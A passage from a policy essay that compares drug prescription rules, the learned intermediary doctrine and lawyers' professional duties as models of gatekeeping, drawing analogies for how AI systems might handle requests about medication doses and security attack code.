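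According to Groban, if a drug harms a patient and the maker had properly warned the doctor, who didn't tell the patient, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker. If the maker didn't properly warn the doctor, the patient can sue the maker, even though the warning was meant for the doctor. The maker doesn't have to warn about speculative risks or risks the medical profession already knows about.

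The doctrine rests on three premises about the prescriber:

1. **She has the expertise to understand the warning.** A patient would struggle to judge a technical account of a rare side effect.
2. **She knows the patient.** In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), in a passage that vLex's *Current Applications & Limitations on the Learned Intermediary Rule* quotes, a federal appeals court describes her choice as resting on "a knowledge of both patient and palliative".
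3. **She can pass the warning on.** She talks to the patient before he takes the drug, while the maker, at least when the doctrine developed, had no sure way to reach him.

Defenders of the doctrine have also used a weaker argument, quoted by Reed Smith, that a patient who received all the technical information might refuse a drug he needs to stay alive. This is close to the hard paternalism that Joel Feinberg rejected, and it is difficult to reconcile with a patient's right to refuse treatment. The doctrine does not need this argument, because the three premises concern who can best explain a risk and give no reason to hide one.

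### When a premise fails

Courts have relaxed the rule where nobody was doing the intermediary's job. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Merrill, 1968), a federal appeals court considered the case of Glynn Davis, who caught polio from Wyeth's vaccine after taking it at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The clinic gave the vaccine to everyone who came, and no doctor weighed the risk for each person. For an adult like Davis, the chance of getting polio was tiny with or without the vaccine, so he had a real choice to make. The court held that Wyeth had to warn people itself or make sure that somebody else did.

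In *Reyes*, a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave the vaccine to a baby, who also developed polio. The judges praised a doctor's knowledge of her patient, but no doctor was involved in this case, and the court again held that Wyeth had a duty to see that the warning reached the family. Even Reed Smith (1997) accepts that courts have long refused to apply the rule to such public vaccination. Section 6(d) covers the same situation by requiring a direct warning to the patient.

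Reed Smith warned in 1997 that drug companies' websites and advertising to consumers might threaten the doctrine, since a company that can advertise to patients can also warn them. New Jersey's highest court accepted much of that argument in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999). Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm, directly to women. The court held that a company that markets a drug to patients also has a duty to warn them, but presumed that a company had met this duty if it followed the FDA's advertising rules.

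But a woman who saw the advertisement still needed a doctor to implant Norplant, and that doctor had the expertise and the chance to examine her and explain the risks. The advertisement weakened the old claim that the maker couldn't reach her, but the rest of the argument largely held. Few other courts have followed *Perez*, which suggests that most care more about whether a doctor made an individual judgement than about where the patient first heard of the drug.

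West Virginia's highest court went further in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007) and declined to adopt the doctrine at all. It cited consumer advertising and patients' larger role in their own care, and reasoned that companies able to warn patients in the exceptional cases could warn them in every case. Connecticut's Supreme Court had considered similar changes in 2001 but preferred to address them through exceptions, in a passage that Syfert reproduces. West Virginia's legislature overrode *Karl* in 2016 with a statute that established the doctrine.

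Connecticut's approach seems better. A leaflet from the manufacturer can add to what a doctor says, but it can't account for how well a particular patient's kidneys work, and *Karl* gave little reason to think it could. A court can require the manufacturer to warn patients directly when no doctor is involved, without assuming that doctors are never involved.

### When the doctor would have prescribed anyway

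Under the doctrine, the maker owes a duty to the doctor, but the patient also has a decision to make. In *Himes*, California's Supreme Court had to work out how that duty and the patient's decision fit together.

Michelle Himes had severe depression. After at least nine drugs had failed, one of her doctors gave her electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. She had 26 sessions. She says that she was warned only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. She sued Somatics, which made the device, for failing to warn her doctor.

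Himes's doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks. Somatics argued that this ended the case, because a stronger warning wouldn't have changed his recommendation, and a federal trial court agreed. The appeals court thought a jury might find that he would have passed a stronger warning on to Himes, and it asked California's highest court whether it could matter that she would probably have refused the treatment.

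Groban answered yes for a unanimous court. A patient can show that the missing warning caused her injury by proving that the doctor would have passed it on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. If the doctor would still have recommended the treatment, she has to show that a prudent person in her position would have refused despite that advice. Her own statement that she would have refused isn't enough, because hindsight could bias it. Groban reasoned that if only the doctor's decision mattered, there would be no need for informed consent.

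The ruling doesn't require the company to warn patients directly, as Himes had wanted, and it didn't decide whether the device had injured her. Sources disagree about how far it departs from the law in other states. Pharmaceutical Online (2024) says that most courts treat the patient's own choice as irrelevant once the doctor testifies that she would have prescribed anyway. Groban denies that courts are nearly unanimous, and points out that in many of the cases Somatics cited, the court never considered Himes's argument. Boranian, a lawyer who writes from the defence side, accepts that the basic duty is unchanged but complains that plaintiffs are already stretching the ruling.

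Somatics also argued that Himes's doctor never read any of the material it sent him. Groban left open whether that would defeat a claim. This matters for any system that relies on an intermediary, because a warning can't protect anyone if the expert who receives it doesn't read it.

### A questionnaire instead of a doctor

For some drugs, the FDA has created an option between ordinary nonprescription sale and prescription. Normally, a nonprescription drug's label has to tell buyers everything they need to choose and use it safely. Under a rule the agency announced in December 2024, a company can propose an extra step for buyers when the label isn't enough. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) gives the example of a questionnaire that helps determine whether the drug is right for the buyer. Someone who completes the step successfully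 can buy the drug without first consulting a health professional. The agency has in mind some drugs that now require a prescription, including drugs for chronic conditions.

If the blood pressure tablet qualified, the FDA would still approve both the tablet and the extra step. The company would have to put the step in place, and the patient's answers would determine whether he could buy the tablet. A questionnaire could cover other drugs and past illnesses, as a doctor's questions do, and could stop a man from buying if he hadn't realised that one of his other medicines made the tablet dangerous. It would also be much harder to overlook than a warning on a leaflet, but it couldn't detect a symptom he didn't know he had. With no prescriber involved, the usual reason for sending warnings to a doctor would disappear, so the company should have to warn the patient directly, as makers of other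 nonprescription drugs do.

Buyers can also lie in their answers. This is tolerable for a drug that mainly endangers the person who takes it, because most people have good reason to answer truthfully and those who lie bear most of the harm themselves. It would be a serious flaw for an opioid, because someone who planned to resell the tablets could give whatever answers were needed to buy them.

The rule took effect later than its original date of 27 January 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Finalizes Rule on ACNU Drugs, Signaling Opening for Next-Gen OTC Drugs* (2025) reports that the new administration's freeze on pending regulations moved the date to 21 March. PolicyRisk's *FDA Delays Nonprescription Drug Rules to May 27* reports a further delay to 27 May. In late July 2026, the FDA's website still listed no approved drug of this kind.

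## What prescription rules achieve and what they cost

To get a prescription, a patient has to visit a doctor, and often has to pay a fee and wait. The usual defence is that the visit keeps people safe. This is hard to test because nearly every rich country enforces similar rules, so researchers have had to study exceptions, such as countries that did not enforce their own rules, drugs that regulators released from prescription control, and states that suddenly tightened their controls.

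### Countries that did not enforce the rules

On a trip to Chile, the economist Sam Peltzman noticed that pharmacies in Santiago displayed well-known American prescription drugs as the sale item of the week. In practice, nobody there needed a prescription, while neighbouring Argentina enforced its rules fairly strictly. *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* (Peltzman, 1987) compared nine middle-income places that enforced prescription rules, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, with thirteen that didn't, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand.

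If prescription rules make people use antibiotics better, fewer people should die of infections in countries that enforce them. Between 1970 and 1980, the death rate from non-viral infections in countries that enforced the rules was a quarter of the rate in countries that didn't. But the enforcing countries were also richer, and once Peltzman adjusted for income, inequality and other factors, he found no statistically significant difference.

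Both groups had about the same average death rate from poisoning in the 1970s, although the richer group should have had a lower one. Peltzman estimated that enforcement raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100%.

He attributed this to the kinds of drugs people took. Total drug consumption didn't seem to depend on enforcement, but where governments enforced the rules, people consumed over 50% more of the stronger drugs that need a prescription in the United States. People who treat themselves tend to avoid strong drugs because they don't know how to use them. If the law sends them to a doctor, they get good advice and a stronger drug. The advice makes that drug safer, but not necessarily safer than the mild remedy they would have bought on their own.

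Peltzman called his evidence crude and tentative, and it supports only weak conclusions. He had only 22 places, and he sorted them by asking people who knew the local drug trade. Governments that enforce prescription rules may differ from those that don't in ways his adjustments missed, such as how carefully officials record a death as a poisoning. With so few places, he could also easily have missed a real effect on infections. He concluded that prescription rules trade immediate safety for possible later benefit, but he counted only deaths, so he couldn't measure pain relieved, disability avoided, or resistant bacteria passed on to other people.

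The study makes it harder to assume that a restriction reduces risk just because it was meant to. Peltzman adds that accidental poisoning deaths in the United States had fallen by about two-thirds in the four decades before 1938, when only about a third of drug purchases involved a prescription. They more than doubled between the late 1930s and the mid-1970s, though he attributes the rise to the many powerful new drugs rather than to the prescription rules.

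### Drugs that no longer need a prescription

The FDA approved the first over-the-counter contraceptive pill in the United States in 2023, and shops began selling it widely in 2024. In *Over-the-Counter Oral Contraceptive Use and Initiation of Contraception*, Rodriguez, Burns and colleagues (2025) surveyed 320 people who had bought the new pill and 666 who had a prescription for the pill, recruited through pharmacies and online. Nearly a third of the over-the-counter buyers had no health insurance, compared with 3.5% of the prescription group. After adjusting for age, rural residence and how strongly people wanted to avoid pregnancy, the researchers estimated that 42.4% of over-the-counter buyers had previously used no modern contraception, compared with 10.6% of prescription users.

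That gap of 31.8 percentage points overstates what the change achieved. Three-quarters of the prescription group were already using a pill, patch or ring, and many were presumably collecting a refill. The study shows that the new pill reached people who had been using nothing, but not how many of them would otherwise have seen a doctor. It also used a convenience sample and measured purchases, not pregnancies or side effects. Only 39% of the over-the-counter buyers had received contraceptive counselling in the past year, compared with 60% of the prescription group, so some may have missed useful advice.

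Naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale over the counter in September 2023. In *Naloxone Availability and Cost After Transition to an Over-the-Counter Product* (Marley, Annis and colleagues, 2024), callers posing as customers phoned 192 North Carolina pharmacies before and after the change. The share that could supply naloxone the same day without a clinician's prescription rose from 42.2% to 57.8%, and the average quoted price fell from roughly $90 to $63. The study had no comparison state, so other causes may explain part of these changes.

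The modest rise in availability is less surprising given that North Carolina had let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription since 2016, though many pharmacies hadn't done so. After the change, the number of chain pharmacies offering same-day supply rose from 50 to 77 out of 97, but the number of independent ones rose only from 24 to 26 out of 87. Of the 93 pharmacies that offered the over-the-counter version, 60 kept it behind the counter, so customers still had to ask for it. *Availability of Naloxone in Retail Pharmacies Following Introduction of Over-the-Counter Status* reports a similar figure for same-day supply, 61.4%, across 1,108 pharmacies nationwide.

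Jacobson and Powell (2025) surveyed 1,515 American adults in June 2024 for *Early estimates of awareness and uptake of over-the-counter naloxone*. Only 3.6% had obtained naloxone over the counter, but the figure was 19.7% among people who thought they were very likely to overdose. That second figure comes from 71 people in an online panel, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. Nobody has a good count of total use because pharmacy dispensing data leave out over-the-counter sales, as *Naloxone Knowledge, Carrying, Purchase, and Use* notes. There is decent evidence that naloxone became easier to buy, but none of the evidence here shows whether fewer people died.

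### A safety programme that the FDA dropped

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs haven't helped. According to The Medical Letter (2025), it is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic for the disease, and better than others at reducing the risk of suicide. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to a fatal infection. For years, in addition to a prescription, the FDA required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol in a special programme. Doctors had to report blood counts, which pharmacists checked before dispensing the drug.

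The agency ended the programme in June 2025. FDA (2025) explains that more doctors understood the danger than when clozapine was approved in 1989, although the danger remand is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero. The agency drew on studies covering 20 years of data and on its outside advisers, who agreed that blood tests should continue but thought they no longer needed to be documented through the programme. Patients and carers had also told the agency that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA concluded that the label, with its boxed warning and a new patient guide, was enough.

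Patients still need a prescription for clozapine, and the FDA still recommends the same blood tests. But a pharmacist may now dispense the drug without seeing a blood count, so patients lose the second check. ASCP, a society of clinical psychopharmacologists, notes that prescribers can now base monitoring decisions on the individual patient's welfare. That helps a patient who would otherwise go without the drug because of one late test, but it leaves a patient with a careless doctor less protected.

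It is too early to say whether the FDA was right. Its statement doesn't estimate how many patients the programme kept off clozapine or how many infections it prevented. In Psychiatric Times' *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine*, editor in chief John J. Miller says he expects more people to take the drug. But he also says that patients' unwillingness to have the blood tests was one of the largest obstacles, and dropping the paperwork doesn't remove the tests.

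### Doctors who prescribed too many opioids

US opioid prescriptions rose by 300% between 1999 and 2010, and deaths from opioid poisoning more than quadrupled. Prescription rules should have prevented much of this, since patients could legally get these drugs only through a licensed prescriber.

Some of the failure began with the manufacturer, whose label and sales representatives gave doctors bad information. Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, recount that the company promoted it aggressively for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, although earlier guidance had reserved opioids mainly for acute and cancer pain. The drug's original label falsely stated that people were less likely to abuse it. In 2007, Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading users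 about the risk of addiction.

Doctors also didn't know what other doctors were prescribing. States tried to fix this with databases that list each patient's prescriptions for controlled drugs, but few doctors checked them voluntarily. In Florida, fewer than one in ten physicians had created a login after the first year. Some states then required doctors to check. When New York did so in 2013, daily searches rose from under 400 to more than 40,000.

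Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, tested whether prescription databases changed how patients obtained opioids. They used claims from a random 5% of patients in Medicare's drug programme, which covers elderly and disabled people. The sample included about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. They compared changes in states that introduced a rule with changes over the same period in states that didn't. The databases had no measurable benefit in the seventeen states where doctors didn't have to check them. In the ten states where doctors did, the share of opioid users who got prescriptions from five or more prescribers within six months fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by 16%. Large prescriptions to cancer patients became more common, perhaps because doctors felt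 safer prescribing after seeing a clean record.

The estimated fall in opioid poisonings was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because only about 0.2% of opioid users are poisoned in each half-year. Buchmueller and Carey suggest that patients may have found other ways to keep up their supply, and found some evidence that more people went to prescribers in other states. However, they also cite a 2016 study by Dowell and colleagues that linked mandatory checks to fewer overdose deaths.

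It is also unclear why mandatory checks reduced prescribing. A doctor might refuse because the database shows five other prescribers, or because searching it is a nuisance. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson studied Kentucky's rule in *How Do Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce Opioid Prescribing?* and concluded that the information mattered but the nuisance explained most of the decline. In the published version, *Hassle Costs versus Information* (2024), they report that the nuisance reduced prescriptions even to patients new to opioids, whose records would show nothing suspicious. It didn't deter doctors from prescribing to the patients who would benefit most, however. The extra work may therefore have roughly sorted patients by need, but a fall in prescriptions still isn't good evidence that doctors were identifying the right people to refuse.

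### What happened when OxyContin became harder to misuse

People who misused OxyContin often crushed the pill to release twelve hours' worth of the drug at once. In 2010 Purdue replaced the pill with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pill whole could use it as before, so the restriction seemed likely to affect only misuse.

The new OxyContin pill replaced the old one in every state at once in 2010, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. The rate ranged from 0.26% of residents in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Any effect of the new pill should have been largest where misuse had been most common. Misuse fell most in those states, but heroin deaths also rose most there, starting the year after the change. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse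 states. The researchers estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

The heroin result is fairly convincing because of its timing and the similar trends beforehand. It also fits an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, most of them with heroin, and only 3% had stopped using drugs. The figure for total deaths is less certain. Deaths from prescription opioids were already growing faster in high-misuse states, which makes it hard to estimate how many the new pill prevented. The data also end in 2013, too soon to show whether fewer people became addicted later because the first pill they tried was harder to abuse.

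### When a gatekeeper helps

These cases suggest that a gatekeeper is most useful when she knows something the user doesn't. A clozapine patient can't feel his white blood cell count falling, so somebody has to test it. A woman choosing a progestin-only pill mostly needs to know her own medical history, and Rodriguez and colleagues cite trials in which buyers screened themselves easily. The gatekeeper also has to look at the information, since voluntary opioid databases had no measurable effect. But Kentucky's rule gave doctors extra work as well as information, so we can't credit its whole effect to what they learned.

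It also seems sensible that a gatekeeper shouldn't earn more by saying yes. Purdue profited from every pill, and some clinics, known as pill mills, made a business of prescribing opioids. But none of these studies compares gatekeepers who were paid differently for the same decision. Buchmueller and Carey found mixed results in three states that passed laws regulating pain clinics but had no mandatory checks, and those laws changed much more than pay. Making pay independent of the decision isn't enough to prevent misuse. Medicare paid about $119 for a new patient's visit whether or not the doctor prescribed anything, and patients still collected opioids from five doctors at a time.

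The evidence on substitutes is the strongest. A restriction can backfire if the people it stops can easily get something worse, as OxyContin users could with heroin. A woman who can't get the pill may go without contraception, and a patient who can't get clozapine may have to take a drug that has already proved ineffective for him. But people don't always switch to something more dangerous. Peltzman expected that if the law stopped requiring prescriptions, many people would move from strong drugs to milder ones. Perhaps the difference is that the people he had in mind only wanted to get better, while many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids. An AI user whom a developer turns away may also have a substitute, such as an open-weight model with no safeguards.

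It is hard to know which of these conditions matters most because they tend to occur together. With opioids, doctors lacked records, the manufacturer misled them for profit, and heroin was available, so we can't tell from the epidemic what would have happened if only one of those things had been different. The new OxyContin pill is better evidence about substitution alone, but it involved no gatekeeper, because Purdue changed the product for everyone.

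Most of this research also concerns harm to the person taking the drug. Buchmueller and Carey counted poisonings among Medicare patients, so if a patient sold his pills and the buyer died, that death wouldn't appear in their results. Mandatory checks may therefore have protected other people more than the study could detect. This makes the evidence more useful for judging the case of the patient asking about his own dose than that of the security tester, whose code could harm others.

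## How lawyers share control with clients and with the state

Prescription rules mostly protect the person who takes the drug. Legal advice can also hurt outsiders, because a client can use it to cheat a creditor or hide money from the tax authority. A lawyer has to serve her client loyally and still refuse to help with some of what he wants, so she is a better comparison than a doctor for the freelance security tester's case.

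In the United States, lawyers' duties mostly follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template written by a national association of lawyers. They take effect in a state only when it adopts them, usually through its highest court, and states often change the wording.

### The client's goals and the lawyer's methods

Rule 1.2(a), reproduced in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case. The client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead and whether to testify. The rule requires the lawyer only to consult the client about the means, although people often say that she decides them. In a comment on its own version, the D.C. Bar recommends that the lawyer take responsibility for technical and tactical questions and defer to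 the client about expense and concern for others who might be harmed.

Suppose a landlord wants his flat back from a tenant who has stopped paying rent. The lawyer works out which notice to serve and what evidence the court will require. The landlord decides whether the case is worth the fees, and whether to give the tenant another month because she is ill. The lawyer can urge him to be kind, but if the eviction is lawful, the tenant's hardship doesn't give the lawyer a veto.

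The client decides whether to admit guilt, even when his life is at stake. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), McCoy was charged with three murders and insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was guilty, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because that decision belonged to McCoy.

### A client with a tax scheme

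A restaurant owner wants to pay less tax. A friend has told him to set up a company in a low-tax country and have his restaurant pay that company a large fee to use the restaurant's own name. He asks a lawyer how much of this the law allows.

Minnesota's Rule 1.2(d) bars the lawyer from advising or helping him to do anything she knows is criminal or fraudulent. But she may discuss the legal consequences of anything he proposes and help him make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means. She can tell him that the fee is more likely to survive an audit if the foreign company really manages the brand and charges what a stranger would pay. She can also tell him that the penalty for fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax and that he could go to prison. If the law is unclear, she can help him claim the deduction openly and defend it in court. She can't draw up a contract with a false date to make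 the arrangement look older.

A lawyer's answer about what auditors look for is dual use, since a client planning fraud would also want to know. A comment to the Model Rules distinguishes analysing questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime with impunity. The lawyer can explain why a backdated contract is fraud, but she can't tell a client how to make one that an auditor would believe. If the client misuses an honest explanation, that alone doesn't make her a party to his fraud.

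A lawyer's duty depends on what she "knows", which means actual knowledge, though a disciplinary body can infer it from the circumstances. She isn't supposed to protect herself by avoiding the facts. Since 2023, Model Rule 1.16 has expressly required lawyers to look into the circumstances before they accept a client and while they represent him.

Suppose the client then tells his lawyer that he will backdate the contract himself. Rule 1.6 requires her to keep what she learns about his case confidential, with a few exceptions. She may reveal what is necessary to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to prevent a crime or fraud that the client is using her services to commit and that would badly damage someone's finances. She may therefore be free to report him if she set up the foreign company he is using to cheat, but she probably has to stay silent if he only asked general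 questions and then forged the contract alone. The Model Rules allow these disclosures but don't require them. Some states go further. New Jersey, for example, requires lawyers to report certain planned crimes and frauds.

The usual argument for confidentiality is that clients who trust their lawyer tell her embarrassing facts, which gives her a chance to talk them out of breaking the law. The drafters wrote that almost all clients follow the advice they get. That may be true, but the drafters relied on lawyers' own experience, and confidentiality makes the claim very hard for anyone else to check.

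The lawyer may also have a conflict of interest. She may represent the owner's business partner, who would share the blame for a false return, or the promoter of the scheme may pay her for each client she brings in. Under Rule 1.7, she can continue only if she reasonably believes she can represent each client competently and each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Even with consent, she could not represent both partners if one sued the other. Fees from tax advice have corrupted lawyers before. The Texas firm Jenkens & Gilchrist closed in 2007 and agreed to pay a $76 million penalty after some of its lawyers had sold opinion letters supporting abusive tax shelters.

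If a client keeps trying to use his lawyer's work for fraud after she has explained why she can't help, Rule 1.16 requires her to withdraw. She may also withdraw if he insists on something lawful that she finds repugnant, although during a lawsuit she may need the court's permission. When she withdraws, she has to return his papers and avoid harming him needlessly. Sometimes she also has to disown a document she wrote so that he can't keep deceiving people with it. But she generally can't tell his next lawyer why she left, and if he has learned to reveal less, the next lawyer may help him in good faith.

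### When the law should recruit a gatekeeper

The state could punish the restaurant owner directly, so it isn't obvious why the lawyer should have to do any of this. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but didn't commit or mainly profit from. He distinguished gatekeepers, who withhold something the wrongdoer needs, from whistleblowers, who disclose the misconduct. The tax lawyer acts as a gatekeeper when she withdraws, and would be a whistleblower if she reported her client.

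Kraakman thought that making gatekeepers liable was likely to be justified only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers well enough. The managers of a failing company may fake its accounts because they expect to lose everything anyway, so the threat of a fine adds little.
2. The gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop it. An auditor has a reputation to protect, but the company it audits pays its fees. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts.
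3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, even though the wrongdoers would like to go elsewhere. A company can't sell shares to the American public without audited accounts, so it is stuck if every auditor refuses. A drunk whom one bar turns away can walk to the next.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. A shop assistant can read the birth date on a buyer's identity card in a few seconds. An employer who has to confirm that new staff may work in the country has a harder job, because a good forgery looks genuine. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* describes the effort to use employers this way as a chronic failure.

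A tax lawyer is well placed to detect misconduct, because her client has probably told her what he is planning. She is much less reliable at preventing it, because he can hire someone else or file a false return on his own. Her refusal matters most for an elaborate scheme that nobody will invest in without a lawyer's opinion letter, and hardly at all if the client simply leaves cash sales off his books.

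A lawyer facing liability may turn away honest clients whose affairs merely look complicated, much as a pharmacist who fears penalties may turn away honest patients. Holding the lawyer liable only for what she knows makes this less likely, but it lets more dishonest clients through.

### The licence to give advice

The state also decides who may be the intermediary. In most of the United States, a person needs a law licence to advise someone else about their specific legal problem. Getting a licence usually requires a law degree, an exam and a character check. Lawyers call breaking this rule the unauthorised practice of law, and even free, correct advice can break it.

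Upsolve, a nonprofit, challenged New York's rule on behalf of people sued over debts. These cases make up about a quarter of all lawsuits in the state's courts, according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 70 to 90% of them, the defendant never responds and loses by default, so the creditor doesn't have to prove anything. Many of the claims are meritless, and some defendants owe nothing. Defendants who lose may have their wages garnished or be evicted.

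New York has offered defendants a one-page form with boxes to tick since at least 2015, but the choices include defences such as the creditor's failure to "mitigate damages" and laches (unfair delay). Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to advise people on whether to answer the lawsuit, which boxes to tick and where to send the form. The volunteers would charge nothing, follow a guide that outside experts had reviewed, and keep to lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. One would be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose neighbours already came to him for help. He had to send them to agencies with long waiting lists, and some got help too late.

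A federal trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the case in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He wrote that an untrained adviser may overlook a defence, and that one of bad character may hide a conflict of interest or encourage a client to mislead the court. The risk is greatest when someone is already being sued. He added that New York restricts only advice to a specific person about that person's own case, and that Upsolve is free to publish its entire training guide online.

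This produces an odd result. The pastor may hand a neighbour a guide that explains when a debt is too old to collect, but he may not read her court papers and tell her that hers is. Kaplan's explanation is that people are more likely to rely on advice about their own case, so bad advice of that kind does more harm. That seems right, but people rely on individual advice partly because it's more useful. (A chatbot that tailors its answers is hard to place on either side of this line, and a court in Illinois is now considering whether one that helped write legal filings practised law, as Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains.)

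Kaplan also compared the volunteers with lawyers, but most of these defendants have no lawyer and lose without offering a defense. Their realistic alternative to a trained volunteer is usually no help. A volunteer could still do damage, for instance by persuading someone to admit a debt that she could have contested. Kaplan dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so nobody has tested how often that would happen. The case is now back before the appeals court, and the *Amicus Brief* of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that supports Upsolve, identifies the main question as whether the state must show that the advice harms anyone.

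People who want to help poor defendants disagree about whether cheaper advisers would help or exploit those defendants. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal-aid organisations and some civil rights groups supported New York, while the NAACP supported Upsolve. Lawyers' interest in protecting their fees therefore does not fully explain the support for New York.

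Some states have loosened their rules. Arizona licenses legal paraprofessionals, who can advise clients and appear in court without a lawyer's supervision in areas such as family, housing and debt cases. In 2021 it became the first state to drop its ban on nonlawyers owning law firms. Utah opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 that let approved businesses offer legal services in ways the normal rules forbid, provided they reported data to the regulator. Complaints of harm were rare relative to the number of services sold. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a client who never learns that she had a good defence has no reason to complain. Opening the market also doesn't guarantee that poor people benefit. One of the firms that Arizona approved in 2025 belongs to the accounting firm KPMG, which mainly serves businesses.

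England and Wales restrict legal work much less. The law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, and almost anyone may give legal advice, even for a fee. A legal system can therefore do without a general ban on unlicensed advice, though this doesn't settle which system protects clients better.

### Professional advice as free speech

Practising law involves speech, so Americans have challenged rules on who may do it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. If the law is content-neutral, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

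Some lower courts used to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. The Supreme Court rejected that in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California made anti-abortion pregnancy clinics give their clients. It left two exceptions. States can require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and they can regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. A rule that a surgeon must explain the risks before operating is valid under the second exception, because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault.

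In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court applied this to therapy. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity, while letting them support a child's transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The court held, by eight votes to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint when applied to her, and that the lower courts should have examined it far more strictly. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, but Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it that. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states keep their power over medical care even when the care consists of words.

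Chiles already had a licence, so the court didn't decide whether a state can demand one. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, which is different from dictating her opinions. He also left room for malpractice suits, where a client has to prove that bad advice injured him. But he gave little weight to the tradition of licensing counsellors, since the first state bill dated only from 1976. Lawyer licensing is far older, so it should be easier to defend. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law restricting what professionals discuss without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

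Lower courts disagree about how the First Amendment applies to licensing requirements themselves. The Second Circuit held in the Upsolve case that New York's rule regulates speech but is content neutral, because it applies equally to advice for creditors and advice for debtors. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on 30 March 2026, one day before it decided *Chiles*. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to treat clients by video where she had no licence, lost in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy without a license?* (2026) reports that the Washington case was on appeal in November. In North Carolina, a judge decided that a ban on legal advice by nonlawyers regulates conduct, not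 speech. Two paralegals are now citing *Chiles* to try to get that decision overturned, according to Law360's *Paralegals Take NC Legal Advice Law Challenge To 4th Circ* (2026).

For now, a state can fairly safely require advisers to be qualified, but it has a very weak legal case for telling qualified advisers which side of a debate to take. It is still unsettled whether a state can stop a trained volunteer from explaining a form.

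### Serving the client within limits

A doctor controls whether a patient gets a drug, but a lawyer has no comparable control over most of what her client does. She partly makes up for this by learning more about his plans. Medicine also involves confidentiality and duties to outsiders, and a pharmacist must refuse a bogus opioid prescription. But lawyers deal with duties to outsiders constantly, because so many of their clients are in conflict with someone. Lawyers have also developed several alternatives to refusing a client outright. They can explain the law, decline one task, withdraw, or in rare cases warn others.

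An intermediary who followed these rules would tell the patient what dose is safe and what could happen if he took more, because the rules allow her to discuss the consequences of even a foolish plan. She would explain to the security tester how login flaws work. The intermediary could also read the tester's contract in confidence, so the tester wouldn't have to tell more people that her client's website has a security flaw.

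However, the lawyer's standard for refusing looks too lenient for requests for the attack code itself. A lawyer may help unless she knows that her client is planning a crime, and she usually has weeks of meetings and documents to find out. Someone who supplies working code after a single exchange has had no such chance, and the code can cause damage the same day. It makes more sense to ask the tester for proof of her client's permission before supplying the code.

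## AI advice that mainly endangers the person who asks

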